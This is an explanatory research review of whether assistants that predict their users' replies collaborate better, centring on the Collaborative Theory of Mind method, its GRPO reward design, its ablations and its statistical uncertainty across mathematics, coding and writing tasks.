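# Whether Language Models That Predict Their Users' Replies Collaborate Better

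## Why an assistant might forecast its user's reply

A conversational assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Ordinarily the assistant answers without an explicit step that predicts how the user will react. Some researchers now add this step by having the assistant draft an answer, predict the user's reply, and rewrite the draft if the predicted reply is a complaint. Others use predicted or simulated reactions to choose among several possible messages or to train the model. Researchers have to test whether these methods improve conversations of several turns, and most of the experiments are recent.

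One reason for an assistant to forecast its user's reply is that the user has information the assistant lacks, and people seldom put all of it in their first message. For example, a user with a school arithmetic problem might ask how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour. An assistant that answers immediately will say three hours. The user then has to read the solution, notice what is wrong, and reply that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours.

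A forecast would probably not have spared the user that correction, because nothing in the conversation hinted at melting. The assistant would have done better to ask whether anything else affected the count. But if the user had said at the start that the explanation was for a seven-year-old, and the assistant's draft set up an equation, the complaint would have been easy to predict. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026), the most direct test of the idea so far, gives similar examples of predictable corrections, such as a misread constraint, an overlooked requirement, or a format the user has already requested. It also warns that when only the user has the missing fact, predicting the reply means guessing the fact, and revising the draft based on that guess makes the assistant overconfident.

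### What gets lost when the facts arrive in pieces

Jay's snowballs appear in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which measured this problem. The experiment used tasks from existing tests and split each task's single, complete instruction into short pieces that together carry the same information. The snowball problem became five messages. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. At each turn it chose the piece that best fitted the conversation from the full list, reworded it lightly and sent it. The assistant under test was not told that the instruction would arrive in pieces. The tasks covered Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, school mathematics, captions for tables and summaries of long document sets. With 15 models and ten runs of each task, the experiment produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

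Every model did worse on every task when the information came in pieces, losing an average of 39% of its single-message score. (The paper's introduction also gives a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a loss of only 28%, but the 39% figure matches its table of results.) Rewording the instructions explains little of this loss, since the assistant kept about 95% of its original score when it received all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. Scores fell even though the scoring favoured the longer conversations. In the final version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain that an assistant could attempt an answer at every turn and got credit for its best attempt.

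Repeating each task ten times also made it possible to measure the models' ability separately from their consistency. A model's score in its best runs fell by only about 16%, but the gap between its good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled, to around 50 points. So the models could often do the work but often did badly anyway. Answering early seems to be part of the reason. In the code and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 points when the assistant first offered a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Nobody assigned the models to answer early or late, so this is only a correlation.

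Training experiments make this more convincing. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) trained five small open models to hold back or ask for missing details until they had everything, and then to give the answer they would have given to a single complete message. On mathematics tasks, the models recovered to between 92% and 100% of their single-message scores. Because the models learned both behaviours together, the result doesn't isolate the effect of waiting, but it suggests that the drop in scores when details arrive over several messages is mostly due to behaviour rather than ability. The training didn't involve forecasting the user's replies, so it provides a simpler baseline that any forecasting method should outperform.

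Newer models still show the drop, though it has shrunk a good deal on code. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and put the loss at 33%, with some models losing only 10% to 20% on Python. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, reran the original 627 tasks on five models and found drops from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of the tasks for eight models and found that accuracy fell from 91.7% with one message to 55.4% over several. They counted only the last answer, which is a harsher rule than the original.

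The average obscures a large difference between tasks. In that last test, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 96% to 93% on code but from 94% to 43% on database queries. The database figure may be unreliable, however. Five of the eight models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks, and such similar scores from such different models suggest a ceiling in the test itself. Stronger models have come out since these reruns, and the progress on code is some reason to expect smaller losses from them, at least on code.

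Extra turns also seem to harm the assistant's work, as well as trying the user's patience. When Chen, Chen and colleagues inserted two messages that only clarified an existing requirement, accuracy dropped by another 4.4 points. Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced each of the assistant's earlier messages with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last answer again. The average score over all tasks rose by only 0.03, because scores on tool calls rose by 0.22 while scores on code fell by 0.13, presumably because earlier drafts of a program are often worth building on. On some tasks, an assistant that caught a bad draft before sending it might therefore benefit both from sparing the user a correction and from keeping misleading text out of the rest of the conversation.

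It is less clear how far these numbers carry over to real conversations. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated users are passive, supplying the next piece of information without correcting the assistant's wrong assumptions. Laban and colleagues report much the same from their own transcripts, in which the simulated user rarely pushed back. They nonetheless expect real conversations to go worse than simulated ones, because their simulated users always supply every necessary fact and never get sidetracked or discouraged. Both points are reasonable, but the first suggests that simulations make assistants look worse than they would with real users, and the second suggests the opposite. The passivity matters a lot for forecasting, because predicting a complaint is useful only if the user would have made one.

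### Terms the experiments rely on

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else knows, wants and intends, and so how they will act. Psychologists have used the term since a 1978 paper on chimpanzees. Zeng and colleagues are encouraged by a finding that groups of people whose members score higher on a test of theory of mind do better on a broad range of joint tasks, even when they communicate only by text. This correlation among humans motivates the work on assistants, but it is not evidence that the same holds for them. From here on, "forecast" means something narrower than theory of mind, the assistant's own prediction of what the user will say in reply to a given message. An assistant could forecast quite well just by learning which complaints are common.

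Almost all the experiments replace the user with a user simulator, a language model instructed to play the user and given information that the assistant cannot see, such as the full list of requirements. Simulators are cheap and can repeat the same task hundreds of times, which training requires and no human volunteer would tolerate.

Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of copying examples. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. Group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a version that scores each conversation against others on the same task. Suppose an assistant has four conversations about one mathematics problem and solves it in one of them, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation, a measure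 of spread, is 0.5. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the successful conversation a score of +1.5 and each failure −0.5. Training then makes the assistant's messages in the successful conversation more probable and those in the other three less probable. If all four had succeeded, every score would be zero and the rewards would not change the model.

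As the example shows, one weakness is that the whole conversation gets a single number, which doesn't identify the message that went wrong. Forecasts are appealing as a training target partly because the model can learn from each word of the user's actual reply.

An ablation is a version of a system with one component removed, which researchers use to measure what that component contributes. An assistant that drafts, forecasts and revises may beat a plain one simply because it writes more drafts. Testing this requires a version that keeps the drafting but drops the training on forecasts. The standard error is the expected size of the chance variation in a measured average. If an assistant averages 50 points with a standard error of 3, the measured average would fall within 3 points of the true one in about two out of three repeats of the experiment, and within 6 points in about nineteen out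 of twenty. The difference between two such averages has a larger standard error, about 4.2 if the two systems faced separate tasks and usually less if they faced the same ones.

### Where a prediction of the user can enter

The most literal use of a forecast is to revise a draft before the user sees it. The assistant writes its explanation of the snowball problem, forecasts that the user will find it too hard for a seven-year-old, and shows the user only a plainer version. Collaborative Theory of Mind works this way. The procedure resembles self-critique, an older technique in which a model lists the flaws in its own draft and then fixes them, but self-critique doesn't require the model to predict what this particular user would say. With a forecast, researchers can compare the prediction with the user's actual reply and train the model on the mismatch.

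An assistant can also use predictions to choose between possible messages. It writes several candidates, imagines the user's reaction to each, perhaps over several further turns, and sends the one with the best imagined outcome. Imagining later turns before choosing what to say now is called lookahead. Choosing between candidates is less demanding in one respect, since the forecasts only have to rank them correctly. The assistant would still choose the right message if its forecasts were all too optimistic by the same amount.

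An assistant can also use forecasts to decide whether to ask a question. Here, the forecast's uncertainty is more useful than its content. A question requires the user to reply, so it is worth asking only if the possible replies would lead to different answers. If every predicted reply is that nothing else affects the snowball count, the assistant may as well answer without asking, but if the predictions vary widely, it should ask.

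Some methods use prediction only during training. CollabLLM, for instance, has a simulated user continue the conversation from a candidate message and bases the reward on how those later turns go. The trained assistant makes no explicit forecast when it talks to a real person. Any anticipation is in its habits, such as asking early about the intended reader. It therefore responds as quickly as an ordinary assistant, but there is no written prediction to compare with the user's actual reply.

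Forecasting a reply differs from learning from it after it arrives, which every chat assistant does to some degree. If the user says that the snowballs melt, the next answer takes that into account. Developers can also collect such corrections and train later models on them. In either case, the user has already had to make the correction. Developers may well train a forecasting assistant on past replies too, but they do so to make the next correction unnecessary.

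### Three meanings of "better"

An assistant can collaborate better by producing better finished work, which the task score measures as problems solved, unit tests passed (small automatic checks that a program does what it should), or overlap with a reference document. It can also get the same work done with less user effort, meaning fewer and shorter replies. Finally, real people may prefer working with it.

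Task quality, user effort and user preference don't always improve together. An assistant that delivers one poor draft and ends the conversation demands no further effort from the user. Another might ask ten good questions and reach a perfect score but exhaust the user's patience. People might also prefer an assistant that has learned to anticipate their approval over one that tells them their plan won't work. Simulated users can provide thousands of measurements of quality and effort, but preference has to come from people, and Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users the most important next step for their method.

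## How Collaborative Theory of Mind drafts, predicts and revises

Collaborative Theory of Mind, or CToM, is a procedure for writing answers and a method for training a model to follow it. Zeng and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, as the assistant and the larger Qwen3-32B as the user simulator. They trained a separate version of the assistant for each of three kinds of work, and the simulator has different private information in each.

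| | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What only the simulated user has | The correct answer | The full description of what the function must do | The author's notes and a target length |
| What it may give away | That an answer is wrong, and which step | Answers to questions, and the most important mismatch in a draft | The least it can say to answer a question, and the most important fault in a draft |
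| Task score | 1 if any visible message contains the correct answer, otherwise 0 | Share of unit tests passed | ROUGE-L overlap with the reference article |
| Most assistant turns | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| User's token limit per turn | 332 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Assistant's visible token limit per turn | 1,024 | 600 | 900 |

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The token limits matter mainly because the reward uses them to put long and short conversations on a common scale.

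### Plan, then ask, draft or commit

The assistant begins each turn by writing a hidden plan of two or three sentences, covering what it still doesn't know, whether the user could supply it, and what to do next. It then picks one of three actions by writing a single letter. Asking sends the user one question. Drafting starts the hidden loop. Committing submits the last draft the user saw, without changes, so the assistant can commit only after showing the user a draft. In mathematics, the conversation also ends automatically once the assistant shows a correct answer.

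The assistant predicts only the user's replies to its drafts. The basic instructions also included predicting the user's answer to each question and showing the user that guess for confirmation, but an addendum cancels this. The assistant therefore does not directly use predictions to decide whether to ask a question, and Zeng and colleagues leave that use to future work.

### The hidden loop

When the assistant chooses to draft, it writes a complete solution, function or document. The program running the procedure then opens what looks like a new message from the user, marked as anticipated. The assistant fills it in with the reply it expects, in the user's voice and in no more than three sentences. A classifier labels this forecast as satisfied or unsatisfied. If the label is "satisfied", the user gets the draft. Otherwise the assistant writes a new draft and a new forecast. After three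 revisions, the user gets the latest draft regardless of its forecast.

The old draft and the imagined complaint stay in the text that the model is continuing. The model responds to the complaint as it would to a real one, without any explicit instruction in the loop to fix the problem. This makes good use of chat models' existing ability to respond to complaints.

The classifier is much cruder than the rest of the system. It is a fixed list of word rules that Zeng and colleagues built from phrases in 35,159 simulated replies to mathematics answers and 23,407 simulated reactions to writing drafts. Question marks and phrases such as "wrong", "still", "double-check", "could you", "add" and "instead" count as dissatisfaction. An empty forecast or a clear acceptance counts as satisfaction.

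In mathematics, the rules flagged 95.6% of replies to wrong answers and 19.6% of replies to right ones. These figures come from the simulator's real replies, which also supplied the rules' phrases. They show that the rules can usually recognize a complaint, but they don't measure how often the loop catches an error. The classifier never checks the answer, so if the assistant makes an algebra mistake and predicts that the user will thank it, the mistake reaches the user.

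False alarms could also cause many of the revisions, because most drafts may already be right. Suppose that 75 of 100 drafts are right and that the forecasts are as informative as real replies. The rules would trigger revisions of about 24 of the 25 wrong drafts and about 15 of the 75 right ones, so more than a third of the revisions would be to drafts that were already right. Some of these revisions may be justified, since the simulator is instructed to push back when a correct answer isn't in the required box. A needless revision wastes computation and occasionally spoils a good answer. The classifier may do worse on code, because its rules weren't based on any coding replies.

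### A coding request, as an illustration

This invented example follows the rules of the coding experiment. A user asks for a Python function that takes a list of dated temperature readings and returns monthly averages. The request includes the exact first line of the function. Only the user knows that a reading of −999 means the sensor was off.

The assistant plans to write the obvious version first and chooses to draft. Its first program groups the readings by full date. It forecasts that the user will reply, "This gives me an average per day instead of per month." The word "instead" triggers the classifier, so the user doesn't see this program. The second program groups by month but ignores the year, and the forecast is "This still mixes January 2025 with January 2026." The word "still" triggers another revision. The third program groups by year and month. The forecast is "Looks good,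 thanks," so the user sees this program.

The user replies that readings of −999 should be left out. The assistant's forecast was wrong, but the hidden loop saved the user from making two corrections that the assistant could work out from the request. In its next turn, the assistant drafts a program that skips those readings, correctly forecasts that the user will accept it, and shows it. The user replies "ok", and the assistant commits.

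### Where the training targets come from

CToM trains the assistant to assign high probability to the user's reply to each draft. For the third program in the example, the target is the user's actual reply about the −999 values. The user never saw the first two programs, which were discarded, so Zeng and colleagues use the simulator to generate a counterfactual reply to each. These counterfactual replies serve only as training targets. They don't enter the visible conversation, and discarded drafts don't count towards the task score.

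Without counterfactual replies to the drafts it discards, the assistant would learn mostly from drafts it already expected the user to accept. It would seldom find out whether a user would have made the complaints it predicted, even though those predictions drive its revisions. Only a simulator can readily supply these replies, because a real user would have to read and answer every discarded draft, which is the work the loop is meant to save.

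For later drafts, the counterfactual query includes the assistant's earlier drafts and forecasts. For the second program in the example, the simulator would therefore also receive the first program and the imagined complaint about daily averages, which the user never made. Including them presumably keeps the target consistent with the text the assistant has when it makes its forecast, but the earlier forecasts may also influence the simulator's answer. The actual reply doesn't have this problem because, in the conversation itself, the simulator receives only what the assistant shows it.

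### Learning from the user's words

Prediction supervision is ordinary next-word training applied to the user's side of the conversation. Write $h$ for the text before a draft, $d$ for the draft, and $u_1, \ldots, u_m$ for the tokens of the user's reply $u$. The loss for this reply is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\log \pi_\theta(u \mid h, d) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(u_j \mid h, d, u_1, \ldots, u_{j-1}),$$

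where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns, given its current parameters $\theta$. In words, the model reads the reply one token at a time, and the loss is large when the next token surprises it. If the reply is a single token, "ok", and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. With a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3.

Training replaces the assistant's written forecast with the real or counterfactual reply, and the loss measures how much probability the model assigns to that reply. The loss is therefore lower when the model assigned the reply a higher probability, even if the forecast it wrote was different. The model also has to learn the user's wording, because a paraphrase with the same meaning is a different series of tokens.

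Many of the targets contain information the assistant could not have known. The loss on the −999 reply is high, and training will make such a reply more probable, but at most the assistant will learn a general expectation that users may have rules about missing data, which it can apply to new tasks. The coding version trains on its 480 tasks 16 times, so it may also memorize some of their hidden requirements, which would lower the training loss without helping it write other users' functions.

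### What the conversation as a whole earns

The other part of training is GRPO. For its reward, CToM subtracts a small charge for the user's effort from the task score. The effort cost is

$$C_{\text{effort}} = 0.5\,\frac{n}{N} + 0.1\,\frac{\ell_u}{N B_u} + 0.4\,\frac{\ell_a}{N B_a}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of user messages, including the opening request, and $N$ is the maximum number of assistant turns. The total length of the user's messages is $\ell_u$, and that of the assistant's visible messages is $\ell_a$, both in tokens. $B_u$ and $B_a$ are the limits per turn from the table. Half of the cost thus comes from how often the user has to write, a tenth from how much the user writes, and the remaining four tenths from how much the user has to read. The reward is

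$$R = R_{\text{task}} - 0.01\,C_{\text{effort}},$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is the task score.

In the temperature example, the user sent three messages. Suppose they came to 180 tokens and the assistant's visible messages, including the final submission, came to 540. The coding limits are 6 turns, with 2,000 user tokens and 600 assistant tokens per turn. The three parts of the cost are 0.5 × 3/6 = 0.25, 0.1 × 180/12,000 = 0.0015, and 0.4 × 540/3,600 = 0.06, for a total of 0.3115. If the program passes every unit test, the reward is 1 − 0.01 × 0.3115, or about 0.997.

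If the assistant had committed before dealing with the −999 values, it might have passed only three of the five tests and received a reward slightly below 0.6. One more user message lowers the reward by about 0.0008, while passing another test adds 0.2, so the reward favors getting the correction before committing. The hidden drafts and forecasts don't lower the reward, because the penalty counts only visible text. Nothing in the reward discourages the assistant from using all three revisions and keeping the user waiting.

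### When a small penalty becomes a large one

CToM runs four conversations on each task. The score that GRPO gives each one, called its advantage, is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s + 10^{-6}}.$$

$R_i$ is the reward of conversation $i$, and $\bar{R}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the four conversations' rewards. The tiny number in the denominator prevents division by zero. The advantage also applies to the hidden plans, drafts and forecasts.

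When task scores tie, the effort cost alone determines the advantages, and dividing by the standard deviation can make them large even though the effort weight is only 0.01. Suppose all four conversations pass every test, with effort costs of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Their rewards are 0.998, 0.997, 0.997 and 0.996. The standard deviation is only about 0.0008, so the advantages are roughly +1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. The highest is close to the +1.5 that a single success among three failures would receive.

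This helps when every conversation succeeded, because the assistant learns to succeed with less work for the user. It helps less when they all failed, because it then rewards whichever conversation failed with the least effort, even though that conversation solved nothing. *EFRame* (2025), which proposes a different variant of GRPO, warns of this problem with secondary rewards such as length, and its experiments use right-or-wrong rewards wherever possible. The risk in CToM should be greatest in mathematics, where the task score is always 0 or 1 and ties are common, and lower in writing, where exact ties should be rare.

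One remedy, which CToM does not adopt, is to drop the division and use the plain difference from the average. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends Dr. GRPO, a version that does this, because the division gives too much weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts have the same outcome. With the plain difference, the four successful conversations above would get advantages of only ±0.001 or zero, and the effort cost would have only the small effect its weight suggests. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that hard tasks with only a few successes would also count for less, and those may be some of the most useful.

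Two further safeguards limit how much training changes the model. A clipping rule removes most of the incentive to change a token's probability by more than 20% from its value when the model wrote the conversation. A penalty with a weight of 0.01 discourages the model from drifting from the original Qwen3-8B.

### Keeping imitation from taking over

Both kinds of training change the same parameters, so they can compete. The total loss is

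$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + 0.1\,\eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}},$$

where $\eta$ is a scaling factor between 0 and 1 that training recalculates as it goes:

$$\eta = \min\left(1,\; \frac{0.5\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} \rVert}{\lVert 0.1\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} \rVert}\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ of a loss gives the direction in which to change the parameters, and the bars denote the gradient's size. The formula limits the weighted prediction loss's gradient to half the size of GRPO's. If GRPO's gradient has size 2 and the prediction gradient has size 5, the cap is 1, so $\eta$ is 0.2 and scales the prediction gradient down to 1. If the prediction gradient is already below 1, it stays the same.

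Without this cap, the model might become good at imitating users but neglect their tasks. The cap also means that when conversations have similar outcomes, and GRPO therefore provides little training signal, the model learns less from the users' replies too, even if it predicted them badly.

Prediction supervision trains the forecasts to match what the user would say, while GRPO makes a forecast more probable if it appeared in a successful conversation, whether or not it was accurate. A predicted complaint that the user would never have made could therefore receive a positive advantage if it happened to prompt a useful revision. This is one reason to expect that reinforcement learning alone wouldn't produce accurate forecasts, and Zeng and colleagues found that accuracy improved much less without prediction supervision.

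### Why a forecast can't supply the user's facts

The loop found two mistakes in the temperature program but missed the −999 rule, and a better forecasting model might well have missed it too. The assistant produces its forecast from the conversation and from what it learned in training. If $s$ is the user's private specification, $h$ the conversation and $\hat{u}$ the forecast, then in the notation of information theory

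$$I(s; \hat{u} \mid h) = 0.$$

The forecast therefore adds no information about the specification beyond what is already in the conversation and the model. It can help the assistant make better use of what $h$ contains, such as the word "monthly", and bring up habits common among users, such as wanting missing values ignored. But it can't reveal that this particular user marks missing values with −999.

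Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, collected 1,136 conversations from January to July 2025 in which a user asked ChatGPT to change something it had just produced. Eight language models each read the conversation up to that request and made five guesses at what it would be. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, guessed 57% of the requests that added no new information, but only 18% of those that did. For example, after the assistant polished an email asking for a training session, one user wanted to add that the team's regular Monday meeting could host it. Even the 18% may overstate how much the model inferred from the conversation, because a fixed list of five common requests matched 9%.

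CToM makes only one forecast per draft, and GPT-6.1 Sol's first guess was right for 28% of all requests. The comparison is inexact because Kikuta's models had no training on these users, whereas CToM learns the habits of one simulator. The test also includes only cases where the user wanted a change, so it doesn't measure how well a model predicts whether the user will want one.

A wrong guess can do harm once the assistant acts on it. Suppose the assistant predicts that the user will reply, "Could you leave out anything below −50?" and revises the program accordingly. The program now contains a rule nobody asked for, which removes the −999 values but would also delete genuine readings from a very cold place. The user might not notice the rule, or might reasonably assume that the assistant had a reason for it.

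The coding instructions anticipate this problem by telling the assistant that a forecast is not confirmation and that it should ask the user when its solution depends on an unknown requirement. But the classifier gives the same label to a complaint that follows from the request and to one that the assistant has made up, and the assistant writes another draft in both cases. When the complaint is made up, it would be better to ask the user whether any readings need special treatment.

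Kikuta tested a filter in which a small trained model estimated whether the five guesses were likely to include the real request, so that a system could show only the more promising lists. On a strict setting, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's displayed lists that contained the real request rose from 47% to 62%. However, the filter hid about 72% of all lists, including 63% of those that contained the real request. It did little better than chance when it had only the conversation and not the guesses. A filter like this could make CToM more cautious about acting on its forecasts, but CToM would then catch fewer mistakes.

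### The difference from Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested a form of self-critique in which the model rewrote its answer using its own criticisms and all earlier versions. The model repeated this up to four times, stopping early if its criticism indicated that the answer was good enough. The method requires no training, only instructions with a few worked examples of criticism and revision.

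Self-Refine improved the scores of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 by an average of about 20 points across seven tasks, but by at most 0.2 points on school mathematics. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's criticism of its own mathematics was that everything looked good. When an outside check identified which of GPT-3.5's answers were wrong, its score rose by 4.8 points. Self-Refine also examined 35 failed revisions of programs and mathematics solutions. The criticism had misplaced the error in 33% of them and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the other 6%, the model carried out good advice badly.

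Later models had the same weakness. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. Over five rounds of revision without help, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 1.8 points, to only 31.3%. But when Claude Opus 4.1 received a list of the requirements it had missed, it reached 98.4% by the fifth round. Such a list is close to the marking scheme itself, and there are stronger models now. Still, these results suggest that a loop like CToM's depends mainly on whether the forecast identifies the right problem, since models usually revise well once told what is wrong.

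In Self-Refine's dialogue task, the model rated each draft on ten qualities, including how well it showed an understanding of the user's input and state of mind. But a score of two out of three doesn't predict anything the user will say, so the model can't use later replies to check or correct it.

But forecasting the user's reply can miss errors that the user wouldn't notice but a critic could catch. If a student can't spot a mistake, the correct forecast would be "thanks", and the loop would stop at the wrong answer. This problem hardly arises in CToM's mathematics experiments, because the simulated user has the correct answer and instructions to express doubt about any other. Predicting that user's reply largely means judging whether the answer is right, so prediction supervision may be training a better critic there as much as a better model of a person.

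## What Collaborative Theory of Mind gained in mathematics, coding and writing

Zeng and colleagues compared six versions of Qwen3-8B, each talking to the same simulated user. They turned off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length and can check its work before it answers. A hidden loop of drafts and forecasts may add less to a model that already reasons this way.

The mathematics test had 365 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems in algebra, geometry, probability and number theory. The coding test had 114 tasks from BigCodeBench, which asks for Python functions that combine calls to existing libraries. The writing test had 117 requests based on articles from the website Medium. Each version had eight separate conversations for every mathematics and coding task, and one for every writing request.

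The mathematics problems are fully specified, but the coding and writing requests leave out much of what the user wants. In coding and writing, the assistant must also decide when to submit.

### The six versions and their scores

The untrained model received short instructions with no plan, forecast or hidden revision. Plain GRPO started from the same instructions and trained on the same reward as CToM. To keep the comparison fair, Zeng and colleagues let plain GRPO write as much in one message as CToM may write in a whole turn, including hidden text. In mathematics, the limit was 9,728 tokens. Plain GRPO rarely used this allowance, and its coding conversations averaged 253 tokens. The published token counts for CToM cover only visible text, so we can't tell from them how much more computation the hidden loop used.

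The three ablations keep CToM's instructions and its loop. One drops the effort cost from the reward, another drops prediction supervision, and the third drops both and trains on the task score alone. Scores in the table are out of 100, with standard errors after the ± sign.

| Version | Mathematics | Coding | Writing | Assistant turns (maths / coding / writing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 69.1 ± 2.0 | 34.0 ± 3.2 | 13.7 ± 0.4 | 1.2 / 1.7 / 1.0 |
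| Plain GRPO | 74.1 ± 1.7 | 48.9 ± 3.2 | 17.9 ± 0.3 | 2.2 / 2.0 / 1.0 |
| CToM | 79.6 ± 1.7 | 51.1 ± 3.1 | 19.1 ± 0.5 | 1.8 / 3.6 / 4.9 |
| CToM without effort cost | 82.2 ± 1.6 | 54.4 ± 3.2 | 19.2 ± 0.4 | 1.7 / 4.0 / 6.0 |
| CToM without prediction supervision | 77.8 ± 1.8 | 47.0 ± 3.1 | 18.0 ± 0.4 | 1.7 / 3.8 / 5.7 |
| CToM on task score alone | 77.2 ± 1.8 | 48.1 ± 3.2 | 18.1 ± 0.4 | 1.7 / 4.3 / 5.8 |

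### Against plain GRPO

CToM beat plain GRPO by 5.5 points in mathematics, 2.1 in coding and 1.2 in writing. In coding and writing, the two assistants had different kinds of conversations. The instructions for plain GRPO were to ask questions and then send the complete program or document after a marker that ends the task, with no step for the user to review a draft. In coding it averaged 2.01 turns, which looks like one question followed by one program. In writing it always delivered the document in its first message, although its instructions required it to ask first. The untrained model did the same, which may be why training didn't change this. GRPO can only reinforce behavior that appears in some of the sampled conversations.

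Extra conversation by itself doesn't account for CToM's lead in coding and writing. The ablation without prediction supervision is a good check on this, because it has the same reward as plain GRPO and lets the user review drafts. It scored 1.9 points below plain GRPO in coding and only 0.1 above it in writing, even though the user sent 4.7 replies per writing task. Either this small model makes poor use of feedback or overlap with a reference article is a poor measure of its effect.

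In mathematics, plain GRPO did get feedback on its answers. It used more turns than CToM and about four times as much visible text, but still finished 5.5 points behind. The ablation without prediction supervision also gained about 3.7 of those points, so they come from the instructions and the loop. Prediction supervision adds the other 1.8.

### What prediction supervision adds

Prediction supervision added 1.8 points in mathematics, 4.1 in coding and 1.05 in writing, measured by comparing CToM with the ablation without it. With the effort cost removed from both, the gains were 5.0, 6.3 and 1.1. The effort cost alone made little difference to scores, but combined with prediction supervision it seems to lower them a little, especially in mathematics and coding.

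Both versions in each comparison write forecasts and revise in response to them, but only one was trained on the user's replies. That training could help even without the forecasts. In coding, the simulated user's replies describe how functions should behave. A model that learns to predict thousands of them may learn what such functions usually need, and then write better programs whether or not it reads its own forecasts. The experiment didn't test a version trained on the replies but run without the hidden loop, which would have separated this effect from the benefit of better forecasts.

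### How much of this could be chance

The standard error of the difference between two separate averages is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). Applying this formula to the scores above gives the following differences, with their standard errors in parentheses.

| Comparison | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
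| CToM minus plain GRPO | 5.5 (2.3) | 2.1 (4.5) | 1.16 (0.59) |
| Adding prediction supervision, with effort cost | 1.8 (2.4) | 4.1 (4.4) | 1.05 (0.67) |
| Adding prediction supervision, without effort cost | 5.0 (2.4) | 6.3 (4.5) | 1.11 (0.53) |

The usual rule of thumb is to rely on a difference only if it is at least about twice its standard error. Collaborative Theory of Mind's lead over plain GRPO meets that threshold in mathematics, is right at it in writing, and falls far short in coding. The gains from prediction supervision don't meet it in any of the three domains when the effort cost is included, and only those in mathematics and writing narrowly meet it when the cost is removed.

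These standard errors are probably too large, because all the versions faced the same tasks. Wang compares this to a ten-point gap between two students' exam results, which means more if both sat the same paper than if one may have had an easier paper. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that two models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable if the analysis ignores that they faced the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. The CToM experiment repeated conversations for every mathematics and coding task, so a similar analysis could have detected much smaller differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) had already recommended that researchers publish these paired differences with their standard errors. Zeng and colleagues did not, so it's unclear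 whether a paired analysis would support the coding gain.

All six comparisons of prediction supervision point in the same direction. If each were an independent coin toss, all six would agree about once in 32 tries. But the two comparisons in each domain share their test tasks, so the agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

None of this accounts for chance variation between training runs. Zeng and colleagues trained each version once, with one random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. Other experiments give mixed evidence on how much this matters. *DAGent* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on search tasks from three seeds, and the scores had a standard deviation below 1.6 points. If CToM's scores had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across runs, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, which is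 more than the 1.8-point gain in mathematics.

In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), a modified GRPO scored a point higher than standard GRPO on first attempts with one seed, but lower with the other two. The seed made a larger difference in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Those models were larger and learned by copying examples rather than by reinforcement learning, so *DAGent* is a closer comparison for CToM. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern of CToM's gains, because it would have had to favor the version with prediction supervision in all six pairs of training runs, but it could easily account for the size of any one gain.

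### Mathematics rewards second attempts

The mathematics score counts a correct answer in any visible message, so each objection from the user gives the model another attempt, up to four in total.

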